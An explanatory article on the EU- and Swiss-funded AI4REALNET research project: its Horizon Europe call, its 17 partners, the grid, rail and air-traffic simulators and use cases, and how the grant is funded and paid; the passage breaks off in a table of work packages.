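# AI4REALNET: how the EU project was founded, who takes part, who pays and how it is run

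## The Horizon Europe call and the start of the project

AI4REALNET, short for AI for REAL-world NETwork operation, is a European research project on artificial intelligence for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic. It began on 1 October 2023 and is due to end on 31 March 2027. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC leads the group of 17 organisations from eight countries, and the European Union and the Swiss government fund the project. The partners test their AI on six operating tasks, which they call use cases. In one, software helps a dispatcher reschedule trains after a disruption. In *Artificial Intelligence and humans collaborate to increase safety of critical infrastructures* (2023), INESC TEC described the aim as helping human operators decide faster, not replacing them, although it expected the software to carry out certain tasks on its own.

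### From call to grant agreement

Horizon Europe is the EU's research and innovation funding programme for 2021 to 2027. In the part of it that concerns AI4REALNET, the European Commission decides what research it wants and then publishes calls for proposals, each divided into topics. A call topic is a numbered description of one piece of research, with a budget and a deadline. Organisations that want the money form a consortium, the group that will carry out the project, and write a joint proposal. One of them, the coordinator, represents the others to the Commission and passes on their shares of the grant.

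Independent experts score every proposal on its scientific quality, its likely impact and the soundness of its work plan. The Commission rejects proposals below the minimum score, ranks the rest and funds them from the top until the budget runs out, so a proposal can meet the minimum and still receive no funding.

The winning consortium signs a grant agreement, a contract with the EU that makes the plan in its proposal binding. AI4REALNET's agreement is number 101119527. The agreement divides the work into numbered work packages, each with its own tasks and outputs, and sets dates for the deliverables, which are the reports, datasets or software that the consortium must submit to the Commission. The project's page in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects, is titled *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* and lists a data management plan and a communication plan among the deliverables.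 Another deliverable is a position paper by Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*. It is numbered D2.1 because it is the first deliverable of work package 2. It was due on 30 June 2024, and the partners submitted it two days early, after a reviewer from INESC TEC and one from the French grid operator RTE had read it.

AI4REALNET is a research and innovation action (RIA), the type of Horizon Europe grant for producing new knowledge or testing new technology, not for bringing a product to market.

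### What the Commission asked for

The consortium bid under topic HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-02-01, listed on CORDIS as *AI for human empowerment (AI, Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. The Commission wanted research in which people and AI systems work as partners towards a common goal and learn each other's abilities and roles. It also made trustworthy AI a condition for every proposal. Applicants had to develop methods to explain a system's behaviour to its users, state how well it will perform in a way that others can verify, and settle who is accountable for what it does.

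Each proposal had to focus on one of two research objectives and state which. The first was "truly mixed human-AI initiatives", in which control moves back and forth between person and machine as the situation changes, and the system adapts to the user rather than the reverse. The second was trustworthy hybrid decision support. For this objective, the Commission emphasised uncertainty, anticipation and reliability, and it wanted applicants to check the quality of the decisions that people and AI reach together, as well as the accuracy of the algorithm.

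AI4REALNET's public descriptions do not name the objective it chose, but they point to decision support. The leading goal in the project's official summary, CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, is a new generation of decision-making methods that aim at trustworthiness. The French research institute IRT SystemX, a partner, adds in *AI4REALNET (AI for Real Networks)* that the project's simulators allow a direct assessment of the quality of AI-based decisions, which closely matches the Commission's wording. Some evidence suggests the mixed-initiative objective instead. The consortium also studies "co-learning", in which operator and software learn from each other, and its second progress report to the Commission, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* on CORDIS, describes three levels of control, from full human control to full control by a trustworthy AI. But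 the Commission included "sliding decision-making" in the decision-support objective too, so the three levels fit that objective equally well.

Proposals for every objective also had to meet practical conditions. Applicants had to measure progress with benchmarks and with qualitative and quantitative indicators, and to show the value of their work on illustrative use cases. They had to involve the social sciences and humanities, and to set aside tasks for cooperation with the European Partnership on AI, Data and Robotics, the public-private body whose research agenda the topic served. They also had to share results through the AI-on-demand platform, a public website where European researchers and developers can find and reuse each other's work. AIODP's *AI4REALNET* is the project's entry there.

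The Commission also set a more unusual condition. It told applicants to spend part of their effort on a pilot activity to find new ways for citizens or their representatives to engage with the development of AI. This suits a project on household or medical AI better than one whose users are a few highly trained controllers. The condition can still apply to such a project, because the call covers people's experience at work as well as in daily life, and passengers and electricity customers have an interest in how the networks run.

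### From TRL 2-3 to TRL 4-5

The last condition was that work should start at technology readiness level (TRL) 2 to 3 and reach 4 to 5 by the end of the project. This comes from a copy of the topic kept by Ideal-ist, a network of national advisers on EU funding for digital research. The TRL scale runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has been shown to work in real operation. At level 2 there is a concept, and at level 3 an experiment has shown that it can work. At level 4 the technology has been validated in a laboratory, and at level 5 in a "relevant environment", one that resembles the place of use.

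For a control-room assistant, level 4 could mean that an algorithm relieves overloaded lines on a simulated grid while researchers watch. Level 5 requires a more realistic test, with the operator's interface, data that has gaps and errors, and preferably professional operators. Neither level requires a connection to a live network. A prototype used in an actual control room belongs at level 7, two levels above the project's target.

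The plans for the power-grid software match this. Ricardo Bessa of INESC TEC, who coordinates AI4REALNET, presented them to the open-source foundation LF Energy in February 2026. The partners had built and tested the components separately, and *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) scheduled their integration for April 2026 on a virtual machine at the grid operator RTE.

The step from there to real use is long, partly because of scale. Mussi and colleagues mention a realistic benchmark grid with 186 power lines, and put the French grid at more than 10,000. But AI has already passed level 5 elsewhere. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), the project's framework paper, describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage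 grid. GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against several possible actions, and leaves the choice to them. AI4REALNET's target is therefore modest compared with the most advanced single tool, though the project covers three kinds of network and tests much less mature methods.

### The competition

The topic received 115 proposals for a budget of €16 million. The call's one other topic, on a network of European centres of excellence in AI, received 13 proposals for a budget of €34.5 million.

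The Commission reported the results for the two topics together. Of the 128 proposals, it rejected one as inadmissible and two as ineligible, and 74 passed the quality threshold. The funding requested in those 74 totalled €557.9 million, about eleven times the €50.5 million available.

The joint figures understate how hard it was to win under AI4REALNET's topic. At least 61 of the 74 proposals good enough to fund must have come from "AI for human empowerment", because only 13 were submitted for the centres of excellence. Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid listed a topic with the same title under an earlier number, in *HORIZON-CL4-2022-HUMAN-01-01*, and gave an expected EU contribution of €4 million per project. AI4REALNET's grant is just under that. If the other winners received about as much, the €16 million budget covered four projects, or roughly one in 29 of the proposals submitted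 and one in 15 of those good enough to fund.

HumAIne may have been another winner. Its full title, *Hybrid Human-AI Decision Support for Enhanced Human Empowerment in Dynamic Situations*, combines the name of the topic with one of its two objectives, but this resemblance is weak evidence.

### Earlier work

Some of the project's ideas were in print about a year and a half before the call opened. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), researchers at RTE, described control rooms where operators watch dozens of screens, look for solutions largely by hand and then check them in a simulator. They argued that this way of working could not keep up as more renewable energy made the grid less predictable. They proposed an assistant with a single interface, which they called hypervision. It would sort tasks by priority, show only the information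 relevant to each and recommend actions, and the operator could respond to it and steer it. Operators who rely on persuasive recommendations may lose the skill they need when the system fails, so the researchers wanted the assistant to develop its users' expertise and leave responsibility with them.

Much of this reappears in AI4REALNET. RTE became a partner, and Antoine Marot, the paper's first author, co-wrote the 2025 framework paper and was one of the two reviewers of the position paper. The consortium's second progress report describes a "hypervision tool". In 2020 Marot and colleagues complained of a "fragmented work environment with multi-screen applications", and Bessa used the same words to LF Energy in 2026. People and ideas carried over, but this does not show that the proposal grew out of the paper. The consortium had other sources, among them railway and air traffic research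 in which RTE had no part.

The simulators are directly linked to AI4REALNET because the consortium wrote them into the project's objective. One of its two goals is to speed up the development and testing of new algorithms through "existing open-source digital environments". Mussi and colleagues describe where each of the three environments came from.

RTE built Grid2Op, in which a control program acts on a virtual power grid. A series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network used it to test programs. In one of them, the organisers also scored programs on whether they raised an alarm when they could not solve a problem themselves, which an assistant to human operators needs to be able to do.

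The Swiss and German railways, SBB and Deutsche Bahn, developed Flatland with a community of AI researchers. It reduces a railway to a grid of cells on which many trains must reach their destinations while some break down at random. By mid-2024 it had been used in three competitions, and the project can compare its own solutions with the ones they produced.

The air traffic simulator BlueSky is the oldest of the three. It dates from 2013, and Delft University of Technology is its main developer. It includes models of aircraft performance and a worldwide navigation database.

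The consortium therefore did not have to spend its first years building test environments. The owners of the existing ones, RTE, SBB, Deutsche Bahn and Delft, all joined the project.

### Start and end dates

Applicants had five months to write their proposals. The Commission evaluated them in about four months, within its five-month limit, and then had up to three months to sign the grant agreements.

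| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2022 | The call opens |
| 16 November 2022 | The call closes |
| 22 November 2022 | The Commission publishes the number of proposals |
| 13 March 2023 | The Commission publishes the evaluation results |
| June 2023 | Date by which the Commission expects the first grant agreements |
| 1 October 2023 | AI4REALNET starts |
| 31 March 2027 | AI4REALNET ends, after 42 months |

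The call's deadline fell two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which helps to explain the project's choice of methods. The project summary on CORDIS mentions supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with known answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error from rewards, but it does not mention language models.

Two partners have published other dates. IRT SystemX puts the launch in September 2024 and also gives a duration of 42 months. That date cannot be right, because the consortium delivered its position paper in June 2024. Its second reporting period also began on 1 October 2024, a year after the start date that the other partners give.

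The end date is less certain. *AI4REALNET*, a page from Politecnico di Milano's management department, gives 31 July 2027, four months later than the other sources. An extension would explain the difference, as the Commission can agree to prolong a project by amending its grant agreement. But the same university's electronics and computing department lists the project as lasting 42 months from 1 October 2023, which means it ends on 31 March 2027. The University of Kassel's page, also titled *AI4REALNET*, and the AI-on-demand platform give that date too. The coordinator is the most authoritative source here, and in February 2026 Bessa still gave March 2027 as both the end of the project and the month of the last planned software release, so the July date is probably a mistake.

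## The partners and what each contributes

Five of AI4REALNET's 17 partners run the networks that the project studies, seven are universities and three are research institutes. The other two are enliteAI, an AI company in Vienna, and the Flatland Association in Bern, which hosts the railway simulator's code. Switzerland has four partners, more than any EU country, and the Swiss government funds them separately.

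| Function | Partner | Country | Role in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network operator | RTE | France | Power-grid use cases; developer of Grid2Op |
| Network operator | TenneT | Netherlands | Power-grid use cases; studies of decision tools |
| Network operator | SBB | Switzerland | Rail use cases; co-developer of Flatland |
| Network operator | Deutsche Bahn (DB InfraGO) | Germany | Rail use cases; co-developer of Flatland |
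| Network operator | NAV Portugal | Portugal | Air traffic use cases |
| University | Politecnico di Milano | Italy | Learning algorithms; economic analysis |
| University | TU Delft | Netherlands | Main developer of BlueSky; air traffic research |
| University | University of Amsterdam | Netherlands | AI that builds on engineers' knowledge |
| University | Linköping University | Sweden | Studies of how operators experience AI tools |
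| University | University of Kassel | Germany | Learning algorithms for power grids |
| University | ZHAW (Zurich University of Applied Sciences) | Switzerland | Railway AI; requirements for trustworthy AI |
| University | FHNW (University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland) | Switzerland | Work psychology |
| Research institute | INESC TEC | Portugal | Coordinator; power-grid scenarios |
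| Research institute | Fraunhofer IEE | Germany | Learning algorithms for power grids |
| Research institute | IRT SystemX | France | InteractiveAI platform; conceptual framework |
| Company | enliteAI | Austria | Contributor to the power-grid software |
| Association | Flatland Association | Switzerland | Flatland simulator |

All 17 organisations have authors on *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a 2025 *iScience* article by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues. Published lists of the partners differ in small ways. Deutsche Bahn takes part through its infrastructure subsidiary, formerly DB Netz AG and now DB InfraGO AG. FHNW's page, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation (AI4REALNET)*, has the old name, while ZHAW's page of the same title has the new one. IRT SystemX's *AI for Real-World Network Operations* lists enliteAI and the Flatland Association as academic partners,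 although enliteAI is a company and Flatland is an association.

The role of enliteAI is the least clear. Bessa lists it as the only small or medium-sized company among the eight partners behind AINETUS, the project's open-source assistant for power grids. Its staff co-wrote the project's main papers, but the partners have not described a separate task for it.

### INESC TEC and Ricardo Bessa

INESC TEC, in Porto, coordinates the consortium and also does research, mostly on power grids. Its publications on CORDIS include a paper written with RTE on generating realistic scenarios for the power simulator, and another on what it means for a grid-control AI to be robust and resilient.

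Ricardo Bessa leads the project. When it began, he coordinated INESC TEC's Centre for Power and Energy Systems. By 2026 he headed the institute's power and energy systems domain, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. He is also the first author of *Toward a Holistic Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Safety-Critical Systems* (Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, 2026), a book chapter with authors from 16 of the 17 partners.

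In 2023 Bessa told INESC TEC that he expected a cultural change in control rooms. Managers would need to know what to expect from an AI system, and workers would need to realise that it can be biased or give wrong advice. He also hoped the algorithms would be useful to operators of other networks, such as water distribution and telecommunications.

### The operators and their six use cases

RTE, TenneT, SBB, Deutsche Bahn and NAV Portugal helped to define the problems that the project works on. At a joint workshop, they and the researchers analysed how control-room staff make decisions. The project has two use cases each for power grids, railways and air traffic. The 2024 position paper by Mussi and colleagues credits these to the "industrial partners" of each sector, not to single companies, so RTE and TenneT share the credit for the power cases, and SBB and Deutsche Bahn for the rail cases.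 Both air traffic cases must come from NAV Portugal, the project's only operator in that sector.

**Power.** RTE and TenneT run high-voltage grids. When a line is overloaded or soon will be, their engineers can relieve it by switching connections so that power takes another path, changing the output of generators, limiting consumption or using batteries. *AI assistant supporting human operators' decision-making in managing power grid congestion* describes an AI that would warn of overloads in advance, state its confidence and recommend actions, while keeping alerts few enough for operators to stay focused.

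The second power case is *Sim2Real, transfer AI-assistant from simulation to real-world operation*. The engineers face the same decisions, but some measurements are noisy or missing. The AI would have to cope with these data problems, and the operator could supply missing information when the AI cannot act alone. Grid2Op simulates the grid in both cases.

**Rail.** SBB operates the world's densest mixed-traffic railway network, with more than 12,000 switches, and plans to raise its capacity by 30% by 2040. More than 40,000 trains run on the German network every day. After a breakdown or delay, dispatchers in regional centres decide which trains to slow down, reroute, reorder or move to another platform. Software such as SBB's Rail Control System helps them, but the task is still mainly manual.

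In *Automated re-scheduling in railway operations*, the AI would make these decisions and carry them out. A person would supervise it, adjust settings such as train priority rules, and judge when it needs retraining. In *AI-assisted human re-scheduling in railway operations*, the dispatcher would still decide, and the AI would analyse the trains and tracks in the dispatcher's area and recommend options. Flatland represents the railway in both cases.

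**Air traffic.** Controllers work in sectors, which are blocks of airspace. Supervisors decide when to split a busy sector or merge quiet ones, based on the traffic and the staff available, and they have no integrated tool for this. The *Airspace sectorisation assistant* would recommend splits that balance the controllers' workload or, at higher levels of automation, make the splits itself. The supervisor could guide it towards better proposals.

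The *Flow and airspace management assistant* deals with military airspace. When the armed forces activate an area, flights must detour around it, and air traffic staff must adjust routes and sectors. The AI would suggest sectors and main routes that keep the detours short. BlueSky simulates the traffic for both air traffic cases.

The partners give several reasons for studying the three sectors together. Disruption to these sectors would seriously harm society, and energy and mobility are among five priority sectors in European countries' AI strategies. Staff in all three also face similar decisions, in which they must choose quickly among very many actions, coordinate with other organisations and weigh conflicting goals. Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that rail and air traffic were the most similar, but that the consequences of a decision were largely specific to each sector.

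### The simulators and InteractiveAI

An algorithm that learns by trial and error has to make many mistakes first, so it needs a simulator to practise in. The position paper compares the project's three simulators by what an agent has to deal with in each. An agent is a program that observes the network and acts on it.

| | Grid2Op | Flatland | BlueSky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One | Many | One or many |
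| Size of the observation | Over 4,000 values | Over 32,000 values | Over 20,000 values |
| Possible actions | Over 65,000 separate actions, plus 200 continuous ones | Grow exponentially with the number of trains | Depend on the numbers of sectors and flights |

In Flatland, time moves in equal steps and every train takes exactly one action per step, so a dispatcher's choices multiply with each extra train. Grid2Op is difficult because there are many ways to reconnect a grid. Its companion program, Chronix2Grid, supplies it with artificial but realistic patterns of consumption and renewable generation. BlueSky is modular, so researchers can replace one part, such as the method for detecting conflicts between aircraft, and keep the rest. By September 2025 the partners had added new scenarios to all three simulators and built connectors linking them to the project's AI agents, according to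 CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

IRT SystemX contributes InteractiveAI, which provides a screen where a person can follow the simulated network and respond to the AI. Researchers also need this to study decisions that people and AI make together. The screen shows a live view of the network that the operator can zoom into, a timeline of events, warnings about risks and suggestions from the AI that the operator can adopt. Researchers can use InteractiveAI with different kinds of network and connect different AI agents to it. The consortium also uses it to study operators' workload and trust.

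IRT SystemX also contributes to the project's conceptual work. Milad Leyli-Abadi, who manages the project there, is the first author of *Design of a holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi, Meddeb and colleagues, 2024), the report on which the 2025 framework paper is based.

### The research groups

FHNW's main team, led by Toni Wäfler, belongs to its School of Applied Psychology and applies criteria for good job design to work with AI. Mussi and colleagues, including Wäfler, write in their 2025 article that current decision-support systems often give people more monotonous monitoring to do, which makes them less engaged. They want the tasks left to people to add up to a meaningful role. Automated rail rescheduling is an obvious test of this idea, because it turns a dispatcher into a supervisor of software. According to FHNW's project record, its business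 school also began work on the project in January 2025.

ZHAW takes part through its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and its Institute for Data Science. Some of its researchers study how to draw up requirements for trustworthy AI by assessing a system continuously. The research group Intelligent Systems and AI in Aviation, apparently also at ZHAW, concentrates on railways despite its name. The group works on AI that makes decisions without a dispatcher, on co-learning between people and AI, and on improvements to Flatland.

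Politecnico di Milano has two quite different jobs. Marcello Restelli, who coordinates the university's part, works with colleagues on reinforcement learning, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers experts' goals from their behaviour. This could help in control rooms, where experienced staff may balance goals that nobody has written down as a formula.

The university also does the project's economic analysis. According to Osservatori.net's *AI4REALNET*, its researchers apply their own "proprietary" cost-benefit model to all three sectors. A proprietary model seems hard to reconcile with INESC TEC's promise to make all results open source. If the university publishes only the results, outsiders will not be able to check how they depend on the model's assumptions.

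The University of Amsterdam, TU Delft and IRT SystemX jointly presented the project's "knowledge-assisted AI" in the ADR Association webinar *Knowledge-Assisted AI Applications for Real-World Network Infrastructure*. This approach builds engineers' existing knowledge, such as safety rules, into a learning system, so the system has less to learn by trial and error.

### How the partners combine on grid congestion

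The congestion case needs several kinds of partner. Suppose automatic protection will disconnect an overloaded line at 15:00, and the best remedy takes 20 minutes to work. The operator must then decide by 14:40, which the partners call the "Last Time To Decide" (the deadline minus the time the action needs).

RTE and TenneT know how long a line can tolerate an overload, how quickly a generator can respond and how long staff must wait before they operate a switch again. An algorithm group on its own might leave out the waiting time and produce an agent that scores excellently but gives advice nobody could follow.

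The simulator then has to represent these limits. RTE is responsible for this as the developer of Grid2Op, and INESC TEC generates varied situations for the agent to practise on. Without their work, the algorithm group would have nowhere to train the agent, and the operators could not try out its advice safely.

The groups developing algorithms need methods that can find a good action among tens of thousands in time for someone to use it. One method in AINETUS divides the problem into smaller ones that separate agents can learn, by grouping parts of the grid's state and actions that are closely linked. Politecnico di Milano has published research on this approach. Researchers from Fraunhofer IEE, Kassel and TenneT have trained agents to imitate good solutions, and Fraunhofer and Kassel have also studied how to detect when an agent is likely to fail.

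If a recommendation appears at 14:35, the operator has five minutes to judge it. An operator who trusts the AI too little may reject a good recommendation, while one who trusts it too much may skip a manual step that the grid needs, and the overload may spread to other lines. The human-factors groups study what to show the operator in those five minutes and how to keep the operator using their own judgement. Linköping and TenneT, for example, have evaluated how users experience an AI tool for congestion management.

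AINETUS combines many of these pieces. Its agents and alarm functions work with Grid2Op, and the operator sees their advice in InteractiveAI. LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists eight main contributors, and neither FHNW nor Linköping is among them. IRT SystemX, one of the eight, has expertise in human-machine interaction, and psychologists can influence software without writing code, but the human-factors research still has a less direct route into AINETUS than the algorithms do.

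### Independence and balance

The operators supply the problems and much of the expertise for judging the solutions. They know constraints that a university would probably miss, which makes the work more realistic. They also have good reason to judge strictly, since their own staff would have to work with a bad tool.

The drawback is a loss of independence, especially in the power sector. RTE helped to define the use cases, built the simulator, supplied a reviewer for the position paper and is due to host the integrated software. If its view of a good decision is too narrow, that may affect how the problem is defined, how solutions are tested and how the results are judged. SBB and Deutsche Bahn have a similar double role in rail. Open-source simulators reduce the problem because outside researchers can test other algorithms on them, but those who use Grid2Op still start from RTE's model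 of a grid.

In air traffic, the roles are better separated because TU Delft, not the operator, is the main developer of the simulator. But the project has no second operator to show whether NAV Portugal's problems are typical or specific to Portuguese airspace. TU Delft's expertise partly makes up for this, though it cannot replace the daily experience of another control centre. The partners have not publicly explained why power and rail have two operators each and air traffic only one.

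The publications are spread less evenly across the three sectors than the partners are. Of the 20 that CORDIS lists, 12 have titles about power grids, and none has a title specifically about rail or air traffic. Some of the other eight cover all three sectors or develop general methods, and the list may be incomplete. Still, it suggests that having two operators does not by itself lead to more research on a sector, since rail and power each have two.

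Airlines, airports and air forces are affected by air traffic decisions and take part in them, but none belongs to the consortium. No regulator belongs to it either, although in the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues a regulatory officer checks whether decisions comply with the rules.

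## EU and Swiss funding

The EU pays close to €4 million towards AI4REALNET and the Swiss government pays €2 million, according to INESC TEC. Politecnico di Milano's *Improving sustainability and safety of critical infrastructures with AI* (2023) gives the same amounts and identifies the Swiss funder as the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI). ZHAW, one of the Swiss partners, gives the total budget as €6.18 million.

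The three accounts agree if ZHAW added the EU and Swiss contributions together. The EU pays slightly less than €4 million, so the Swiss part would be a little over €2.18 million, which the other two partners would have rounded down. Some of the gap could also come from exchange rates, because SERI's budget is in Swiss francs, or from the partners' own money.

### Amounts and shares

CORDIS lists an EU contribution of €516,975 for INESC TEC, about 13% of the project's EU funding. It lists the same amount as INESC TEC's total cost, so the EU covers everything the institute expects to spend on the project.

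An equal split of €4 million would give each of the 13 partners outside Switzerland about €308,000 for the 42 months, or €7,300 a month. INESC TEC receives about two thirds more than an equal share, probably because it manages the consortium as well as doing research. The other 12 receive about €290,000 each on average.

The four Swiss partners have more to spend on average than the others. They share €2 million to €2.18 million, an average of €500,000 to €545,000 each, so a quarter of the partners have about a third of the money. High Swiss salaries probably account for much of the difference. ZHAW names eight people on its project team, but an average Swiss share could not pay eight full-time salaries for three and a half years, so most of them presumably work on AI4REALNET part-time.

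AI4REALNET is a small project for the EU. It receives roughly one euro in every 24,000 of Horizon Europe's budget, which is about €95.5 billion according to the University of Bern's *EU Framework Programmes* (2025).

### Why there are two funders

Countries outside the EU can become associated to Horizon Europe, which means they pay into the programme and their organisations can apply for EU grants on almost the same terms as those in member states. Switzerland did not have this status when the Commission awarded the AI4REALNET grant. The EU had treated Switzerland as a "non-associated third country" after a planned framework agreement between the two failed in 2021, according to the Romanian outlet Informat.ro. Swiss researchers could still join European projects, but they could not lead a consortium, and the Swiss government paid for their work from its national budget.

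The difference also affects the partners' legal position. Under the European Commission's *HE MGA — Multi & Mono* (2026), the model for Horizon Europe grant agreements, a beneficiary signs the grant agreement, either directly or through an accession form, and can claim its costs from the EU. An associated partner takes part in the work but cannot charge costs to the grant. The term "associated partner" is confusing because such a partner often comes from a country that is *not* associated to the programme.

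CORDIS lists a coordinator, 12 participants and, separately, four partners. The four are almost certainly the Swiss partners, SBB, ZHAW, FHNW and the Flatland Association, because SERI funds their work. The beneficiaries would then be the coordinator, INESC TEC, and the 12 participants.

The Swiss partners FHNW and ZHAW describe their funding differently. FHNW names SERI first and Horizon Europe second, while ZHAW lists only Horizon Europe as its "funding partner". The project does belong to Horizon Europe, but ZHAW's description leaves unclear who pays ZHAW.

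The arrangement also explains why the EU's total for the project is smaller than ZHAW's. In the standard agreement, the table of participants lists zero costs and a zero grant for every associated partner. The EU budget therefore leaves out the cost of the Swiss work, even though that work is part of the plan the consortium must carry out.

Beneficiaries that rely on associated partners remain solely responsible to the Commission for the result. If the Flatland Association stopped maintaining the railway simulator, for example, INESC TEC and the other beneficiaries would be responsible for the missing work, although they do not control the association's funding. If a beneficiary fails to do its part, the others must find someone else to do it, and the EU does not raise the maximum grant.

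### Switzerland's association in 2025

Switzerland has since joined Horizon Europe. SERI's *Status update* (2025) records that Switzerland and the EU signed the agreement in Bern on 10 November 2025 and made it retroactive to 1 January 2025. A transitional arrangement had already opened almost all 2025 calls to Swiss applicants. The Commission now pays successful Swiss applicants directly, and Switzerland makes a compulsory contribution to the EU in return.

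None of this changed the funding of AI4REALNET, which came out of a 2022 call. According to the University of Bern, if the partners have already signed a grant agreement, the original funder keeps paying until the project ends. Euresearch, the Swiss information network for EU research funding, likewise says in *Status of Switzerland in Horizon Europe* that association does not affect projects awarded up to the 2024 programme year. SERI therefore remains responsible for funding the Swiss partners throughout the project.

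Pressure on SERI's budget probably did not affect the project either. In June 2025 the Swiss government added 75 million francs for participants in the 2021 to 2024 calls, because it expected requests to exceed the available money. SERI also began to rank requests by priority, but only those still pending. Politecnico di Milano had already named SERI as a funder of AI4REALNET in December 2023, so SERI had very likely approved the Swiss partners' request by then.

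Under the new status, SBB or ZHAW could take part in a successor project as a beneficiary or even lead the consortium, and one grant agreement could cover all 17 organisations. Since December 2025, Swiss applicants have had full access to the calls on AI in the programme's 2026 and 2027 plans, including those the EU restricts for strategic reasons.

### Which costs the EU pays

AI4REALNET's grant reimburses costs, so a partner must spend money on the project before it can claim it back. The current edition of the model agreement dates from June 2026, almost three years after the project began. Its list of changes since 2022 includes no changes to the flat rate for indirect costs or the order of payments, so the rules described here should match those that apply to AI4REALNET.

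The EU reimburses up to 100% of eligible costs for a research and innovation action. INESC TEC's figures match this rate, as do those for dAIEDGE, another research and innovation action from the same call. CORDIS's *A network of excellence for distributed, trustworthy, efficient and scalable AI* lists dAIEDGE's total cost and EU contribution as the same sum, €10,746,872. The same rate applies to every beneficiary, so RTE or Deutsche Bahn can claim the same proportion of its costs as a university. Innovation actions, which fund work closer to the market, have a separate rate for profit-making organisations.

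To be eligible, a cost must be necessary for the project, fall within its dates and appear in the partner's accounts. The agreement divides costs into direct and indirect. Direct costs are those a partner can attribute to the project, such as researchers' pay and travel. For equipment, a partner can normally claim only the loss in value during the project, in proportion to how much the project uses it. Indirect costs are shared expenses such as offices, heating and administration. The EU covers these with a flat rate of 25% of most direct costs, so partners do not have to prove the project's share of each expense.

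Suppose a university employs researchers who each cost it €64,500 a year. The agreement divides annual pay by 215 working days, which gives a daily rate of €300. If the researchers together spend 600 days on the project, the calculation is:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Researchers' pay (600 days at €300) | €180,000 |
| Travel and equipment | €20,000 |
| **Direct costs** | **€200,000** |
| Indirect costs (25% of direct costs) | €50,000 |
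| **EU contribution at 100%** | **€250,000** |

The flat rate does not apply to subcontracts. If the university had paid the €20,000 to an outside firm to carry out some of its tasks, the university would receive 25% of €180,000 for indirect costs, or €45,000, and €245,000 in total.

An average beneficiary can afford roughly one full-time researcher throughout the project, or several people who each spend a small part of their time on it. Its share of €308,000 includes about €246,000 for direct costs. At the salary in the example, one full-time researcher costs about €226,000 over 42 months, which leaves €20,000 for other direct costs.

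Junior researchers can cost far less. INESC TEC's *Call for Grant Applications* (2026) offered one research grant on AI4REALNET, supervised by Ricardo Bessa, with a stipend of €1,090.98 or €1,359.64 a month. Six months at the higher rate come to about €8,200. The grant began on 1 October 2026 and runs for five months and 30 days, almost exactly until the project ends on 31 March 2027. INESC TEC can renew it until the end of the project, which would be useful only if the Commission extended AI4REALNET. The renewal clause may be standard wording.

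### When the EU pays

The Commission pays an advance at the start of the project, interim payments during it and the balance afterwards. INESC TEC must pass on the other beneficiaries' shares without unjustified delay and cannot hand this task to another partner.

The Commission holds back part of the advance, equal to 5% to 8% of the maximum grant, for a mutual insurance fund that protects the EU if a partner fails to repay money it owes. On a grant of €4 million, this is €200,000 to €320,000. The fund also protects the partners, because each beneficiary is liable only for its own debts.

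After every reporting period, the consortium has 60 days to submit a report with its financial statements. The Commission then has 90 days to pay, provided that it approves the report. AI4REALNET's second period ran from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025, according to CORDIS. If the first covered the year before and the third covers the remaining 18 months, the standard terms give these deadlines:

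| Payment | Report due | Payment due if the report arrives on its last day |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | None | 21 September 2023, or 30 days after the agreement took effect if that was later |
| First interim payment | 29 November 2024 | 27 February 2025 |
| Second interim payment | 29 November 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Balance | 30 May 2027 | 28 August 2027 |

The Commission can suspend a payment deadline, for instance when it needs more information, so the actual dates may be later.

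The advance and interim payments together cannot exceed 90% of the maximum grant. At least €400,000 of a €4 million grant therefore arrives only after the work is finished, and the partners must cover their last expenses themselves until then. A large grid operator can do this easily, but it is harder for a small company such as enliteAI.

The balance depends on what the partners have spent. The EU pays less if their eligible costs are below the budget, and the partners cover any excess. Beneficiaries may move money between themselves or between cost categories, such as from travel to salaries, without amending the agreement, as long as the work stays essentially the same. INESC TEC's final share may therefore differ from €516,975. The beneficiaries cannot add to a Swiss partner's budget this way, because associated partners have no right to claim from the grant.

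A beneficiary that claims €430,000 or more must also submit an auditor's certificate with its final accounts. INESC TEC is above this threshold, while a partner with an average share is well below it. The threshold rises to €725,000 for organisations whose accounting systems have already passed a special audit. All beneficiaries must keep their records for five years after the final payment, and the Commission can audit them during the first two. If the Commission pays the balance in August 2027, it can audit AI4REALNET's accounts until August 2029.

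These rules cover only the EU's part of the budget. The Swiss partners account to SERI for theirs.

### The funding disclaimer

The project's publications acknowledge both funders. The position paper by Mussi and colleagues also carries a disclaimer that its views are those of the authors and "do not necessarily reflect those of the European Union and SERI". Its recommended way of dividing decisions between operators and software, for example, is therefore not EU or Swiss policy.

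Horizon Europe's standard agreement requires a disclaimer in project communications whatever they conclude, so its presence does not mean that the funders disagree with the paper. The partners appear to have adapted the usual text by adding SERI to the sentence about views. They did not add it to the next sentence, which states that neither the EU nor the "granting authority" (the body that awards the EU grant) is responsible for those views.

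The disclaimer covers only the researchers' conclusions, but the funders still influenced what they studied. The project's emphasis on trustworthiness, for example, partly reflects the conditions of the Commission's call.

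## Work packages, decision-making and outside advice

AI4REALNET has at least five work packages (WPs). The first defines the problems and prepares the simulators, the second and third develop the AI, the fourth tests it, and the fifth covers communication and the use of the results. CORDIS lists 12 public deliverables, and ten of them fit these packages:

| Package | Title or subject | Public deliverables |
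|---|---|---|
| WP1 | Conceptual and Framework Development | Framework and use cases; two versions of the simulators |
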